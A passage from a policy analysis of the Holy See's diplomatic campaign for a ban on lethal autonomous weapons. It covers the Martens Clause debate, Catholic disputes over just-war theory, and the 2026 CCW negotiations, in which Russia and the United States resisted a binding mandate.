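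The conclusion doesn't require Catholic belief. The Holy See bases it on the teaching that God created every person in his image. Mauri notes that other writers reach the same conclusion from Kant's view of persons as ends in themselves, or from the African idea of Ubuntu, on which nobody can be human in isolation. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Its working paper for the GGE's last session (ICRC 2026) would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

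### Mauri's appeal to the Martens Clause

Even a sound moral argument does not make a weapon unlawful. Mauri tries to connect the moral argument to law through the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases that treaties don't cover. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It was a deliberately vague compromise in a dispute over civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be able to execute them, while smaller states wanted them to count as combatants. The CCW repeats the clause in its preamble.

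The Holy See first alluded to the clause in April 2018, when it told the GGE that LAWS might treat behaviour as acceptable because no rule outlaws it, even though morality and public conscience forbid it. The sentry's death would be an example. The Holy See cited the clause by name that August.

Mauri begins with the wording of the Martens Clause, which lists custom alongside humanity and the public conscience. The last two would be redundant if they added nothing to custom. He follows the Italian jurist Paolo Benvenuti, who treats them as universal values whose content becomes clear over time. For early humanitarian lawyers they meant limiting suffering, and in the twentieth century they came to include human rights and dignity. Nobody wrote down that a person must decide on each killing, because no weapon could make that decision. Now that weapons can, Mauri argues, the unstated requirement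 has become visible and already prohibits autonomous killing, even without a treaty. He has some judicial support from the *Kupreškić* case of 2000, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the demands of humanity or public conscience can help to create rules of IHL even where state practice is "scant or inconsistent".

Other lawyers give the clause much less weight. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher think it can at most fill gaps in the law, and they see no gap here. Tyler Evans thinks appeals to it invite fear-mongering. The judge and scholar Theodor Meron wrote that the clause cannot delegitimise a weapon by itself, except in extreme cases. Mauri objects that a source of law either binds or does not, but he concedes that nobody has ever banned a weapon based on the clause alone.

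The public conscience is also hard to determine. When Mauri wrote, about 30 states were calling for a ban. France, Germany and India were not among them, though all three had appealed to the clause or its principles in the debate. In a 2024 statement the Holy See pointed to a conference on regulating autonomous weapons, held in Vienna that April, as a sign of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'". But such a conference mostly attracts people who are already concerned, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

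Mauri's reading of existing law is therefore a minority view and probably would not persuade a government that wants these weapons. It is more useful as a reason to make new law, which is how most states and campaigners use the clause. Mauri also supports a treaty. He sees no contradiction in asking states to write down a prohibition he thinks already exists, because a written one is more certain and more likely to change what armies do. He admits that the argument depends on the target's humanity and does not readily extend to weapons aimed at objects. The November 2026 proposal fits this limit fairly well, because human targets are central to its ban.

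### Easier wars and an arms race

The envoys also argue that possessing such weapons would have harmful consequences even if every attack were lawful. In 2014 Tomasi said that a government takes less political risk in going to war when none of its own soldiers will die, and that other states could copy the weapons without much difficulty once a large power had built them. In 2016 the mission predicted that rapid progress in computing would make the resulting arms race permanently unstable.

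The claim that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war applies equally to cruise missiles and piloted drones, and Tomasi himself called it legitimate to reduce the risk to one's own troops. Mauri sets the claim aside because it concerns the decision to go to war, not the use of force against a particular person. In November 2026 the Holy See raised a concern more specific to autonomy, warning in a passage quoted by Catholic Culture that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. Weapons that wait for human approval give people more time to notice that something has gone wrong. The risk of escalation is a good reason to limit large, fast systems, including those aimed at objects, but a poor reason to prohibit a single munition over one road.

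### The Catholic debate of 2026

The dignity argument assumes that a human being may sometimes kill an enemy soldier. If all killing in war were wrong, a human soldier who killed an enemy would wrong him too, and the argument would not distinguish killing by machines. *Magnifica humanitas* therefore complicated the case by calling just-war theory "outdated", though Leo made an exception for self-defence in the strictest sense. Cardinal Michael Czerny repeated the point in Sofia in November, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026).

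Catholic writers disagree about what Leo meant. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* quotes the scholar Daniel Mahoney, who calls his teaching "functional pacifism", and Robert Royal of the Faith and Reason Institute, who finds it too optimistic about dialogue. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* reports that others, including the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser, observe that Leo still uses just-war criteria when he discusses AI weapons. Their reading suits the Geneva mission better, because proportionality and double effect belong to the just-war tradition. The mission had its own doubts about the theory, and noted in 2015 that people had sometimes used it to justify immoral conflicts. In the November 2026 paper, it took no side in this dispute and did not question the legitimacy of armed defence.

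The most developed Catholic case for military AI comes from Craig Douglas Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) agrees with Leo that nobody should use fully autonomous weapons, but objects to giving up AI that helps people make decisions. He says such systems could identify targets better, detect civilians arriving near a target and allow smaller strikes. He also argues that if democracies abstain, they give an advantage to adversaries who accept no ethical limits, harming the vulnerable people the Pope wants to protect.

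Albert admits that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces civilian harm, and says that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Leo's warning. He therefore wants enforceable law on human control, accountability, testing, legal review and democratic oversight, and wants Congress to make funding conditional on compliance. His position is largely compatible with the Holy See's proposal in Geneva, which concerns LAWS and not every military use of AI. He objects mainly to a general pause on military AI, which he is not certain Leo supports.

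He also worries about human control that exists only on paper. A US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons without defining them. Under time pressure, operators may approve whatever the software proposes. He notes that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors.

The Holy See's paper of November 2026 adds most to the older arguments by calling for "self-aware" human agency. The envoys had written mainly about what machines lack, but "self-aware" sets a standard for the person too. Suppose the munition sends an officer a picture of the sentry and waits for approval. It is the two-hundredth picture of the night, and the officer has four seconds to answer. If the officer approves it by habit, a human being has formally decided and someone will be accountable. But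 the officer has hardly recognised the sentry as a person, so the first premise of the dignity argument rules out this attack too. A treaty would need a rule that inspectors could check, such as a minimum time for each decision or a limit on how many one officer may make in a shift. Neither InfoVaticana nor Catholic Culture mentions such a measure in its account of the paper.

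## What the negotiations show about the campaign's effect

The Holy See's campaign has not produced a treaty, or even formal negotiations on one. CCW parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to draft "an instrument" by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. But far more governments want binding rules than when Tomasi first spoke, and the Holy See may have helped to persuade some of them.

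### From expert meetings to a draft text

The informal expert meetings took place each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in November 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

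The parties have to renew the group's mandate every few years, and each mandate's wording shows how much they could all accept. The December 2021 text is in UN (2022) and the November 2023 text is in UN (2025).

| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | "discuss the questions" at an informal meeting |
| December 2016 | Build on the informal meetings in a group open to all parties |
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
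| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The subject of the group's work became more specific, but the parties have never told the group to negotiate a treaty. The 2026 mandate uses the same verb they accepted in 2021.

The 2023 mandate ran for three years, the group's first of that length, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, merged the states' proposals into a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. Meanwhile the convention's other business had nearly stopped. The November 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks.

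The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. He called it a "monumental result", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the session. The report contains a working characterisation of LAWS rather than a binding definition. Governments also accepted in it that IHL applies to these weapons, that compliance requires control and human judgment, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

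Other passages were removed at the end. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and said that the language on prohibitions was weaker than before. The ICRC said that the text lacked two bans that had broad support, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Ireland, Panama and Cuba objected to the removal of the ethical language.

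The deletions included much of what the Holy See had argued for. Predictability was part of its 2016 test of control, a ban on targeting people was half of the prohibition it proposed that November, and ethics had been its main subject from the start.

### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

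The conference began on 16 November with a dispute over its agenda. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its membership. Stop Killer Robots has an interest in a high count, but a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, gives a similar figure of nearly 100.

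Russia had already told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said LAWS had great advantages for complying with IHL, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The US delegation praised the September report but wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. According to Swissinfo, the United States was among the states at the conference that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

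*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed sessions. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He reports that by Thursday evening delegations had put all the operative parts of the draft mandate in square brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed. Some wanted the group to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". A new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.

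During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the group would still negotiate, and would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

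The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms the final verb, the 2028 date and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. The evidence of responsibility is stronger for Russia than for the United States. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) both name Russia as the obstacle. Løvold blames both governments, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russian.

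Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might seem to fall short. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed it as a step towards drafting. The mandate is progress because the group can now write an instrument and not just list its elements. But any one government can still stop the group from adopting the text, or agree to it only if it is non-binding.

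The Holy See got little of what it had asked for. The mandate requires neither a prohibition nor a binding treaty, and none of the drafts that Løvold describes includes a moratorium. In New York in October 2025, the Holy See (2025) had again backed a treaty by 2026, but that deadline can no longer be met. If Payne's date of 19 November for the Holy See's own paper is right, the paper appeared on the day the draft mandate filled with square brackets, so it can hardly have shaped the draft.

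### What the Holy See can take credit for

Under the consensus rule, persuading one determined opponent matters more than gaining another supporter. The ban on blinding lasers became possible after the United States changed its mind, but no similar change occurred in the negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory committee that its position was unchanged, and it acted on that position in November. The Holy See failed to persuade Russia, as did the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and 98 governments.

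The growth in support is more encouraging. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 30 states in favour of a ban, including the Holy See. Seven years later, 98 states favoured a binding instrument. Support has clearly grown, although the two figures measure different things, since a government can support a treaty that prohibits a few autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. But in the same period the ICRC began calling for binding rules, Guterres set his deadline, and armies used increasingly autonomous drones in several wars. Any of these could explain the increase without the Holy See's influence.

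Six of the seven countries behind the one-year plan, all except New Zealand, have large Catholic populations, which may reflect Catholic influence. However, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the push for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so they may be the governments that usually lead on disarmament. The Holy See was not one of the seven, nor is it among the 44 states named in a joint paper on the GGE by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025).

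There is no sign that many governments changed position because of *Magnifica humanitas*. The joint paper of November 2025 was on behalf of 44 states. In early September 2026, just over three months after the encyclical's release, Brazil called for negotiations in a joint statement on behalf of 47. The comparison is rough because the two texts differ and Algeria spoke separately for the African parties.

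The wording of the GGE's texts is weak evidence of the Holy See's influence because others used the same terms. Balestrero welcomed "human judgement" in the chair's 2024 draft, but the phrase was already in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The ICRC welcomed the September report's language on human control and accountability, saying it had emphasised these points for many years.

The Holy See is more likely to have influenced the ethical language, because it submitted a whole paper in 2021 on turning ethical concerns into rules. But others made moral arguments too. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that Guterres and the ICRC's president had done so in a joint appeal. The Holy See probably helped sustain the discussion of ethics, but it could not keep the ethical language in the agreed text.

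Testimony from negotiators could separate these influences, but little of it is public. Twenty-six states spoke when the preparatory committee discussed LAWS in September. Austria, Panama and Cuba cited the joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president. Nobody cited the Pope or the Holy See, which did not speak in that session. One morning's debate is a small sample, though, and diplomats rarely explain in public who persuaded their ministries. The Associated Press named Leo XIV, along with advocacy and humanitarian groups, among those urging quick action. This shows that his position received publicity, but not that any government changed its instructions because of him.

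The Holy See's alliances make its contribution even harder to isolate. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that grew partly out of the Catholic movement Pax Christi, helped found the mission's partner, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That campaign began its public work in April 2013, seven months before Tomasi's first speech, so it may have influenced the Holy See at least as much as the Holy See influenced it. The same may be true of the ICRC. In September 2026 the ICRC regretted the absence of two bans, and the two that the Holy See proposed in November closely resembled them.

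The Holy See's seat as a party gives it one advantage over its campaigning allies. In September, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental groups would keep to their specialities and make no accusations against states, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the opening session. The Holy See's diplomats faced no such condition. They may have changed some minds in private, but the public record would not show it.

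### Whether to leave the CCW

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that governments serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. States had already negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions that way, without needing the consent of the largest military powers. Willing states could do the same with a stricter text on autonomous weapons, and might hope that it would put political pressure on those that stayed out.

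Singapore gave the main objection in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and operating LAWS. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also feared that separate processes would produce competing rules. Russia called other forums counterproductive, though it has an interest in keeping the issue where it has a veto.

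Other governments are losing patience with the CCW. Brazil (2025) complained that procedural disputes had prevented substantive discussion. In September 2026 its delegation still called the convention the best path, but said the goal could not wait indefinitely. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Using Article 8 might overcome a refusal to start negotiations, but probably not a refusal to adopt the result.

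The mines treaty is also a less encouraging precedent than it was, because some governments have recently withdrawn from it. The Holy See expressed grave concern about these withdrawals in its October 2025 statement. They suggest that even a successful treaty can lose members when governments feel threatened, although governments can also withdraw from a CCW protocol.

The Holy See does not appear to have taken a public position on moving negotiations out of the CCW. Jurkovič wanted the convention itself to ban LAWS, and the mission took its latest proposal there. But the Holy See has also supported a treaty in UN debates in New York, and it welcomed the Vienna conference of 2024, which was outside the CCW. Crux reports that in February 2026 Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, that a stalemate had held it "hostage" for years and deprived it of its reason for existing.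 The Holy See also signed the mines treaty and was among the first four states to ratify the one on cluster munitions. It would therefore probably join negotiations on autonomous weapons outside the CCW if other states began them.
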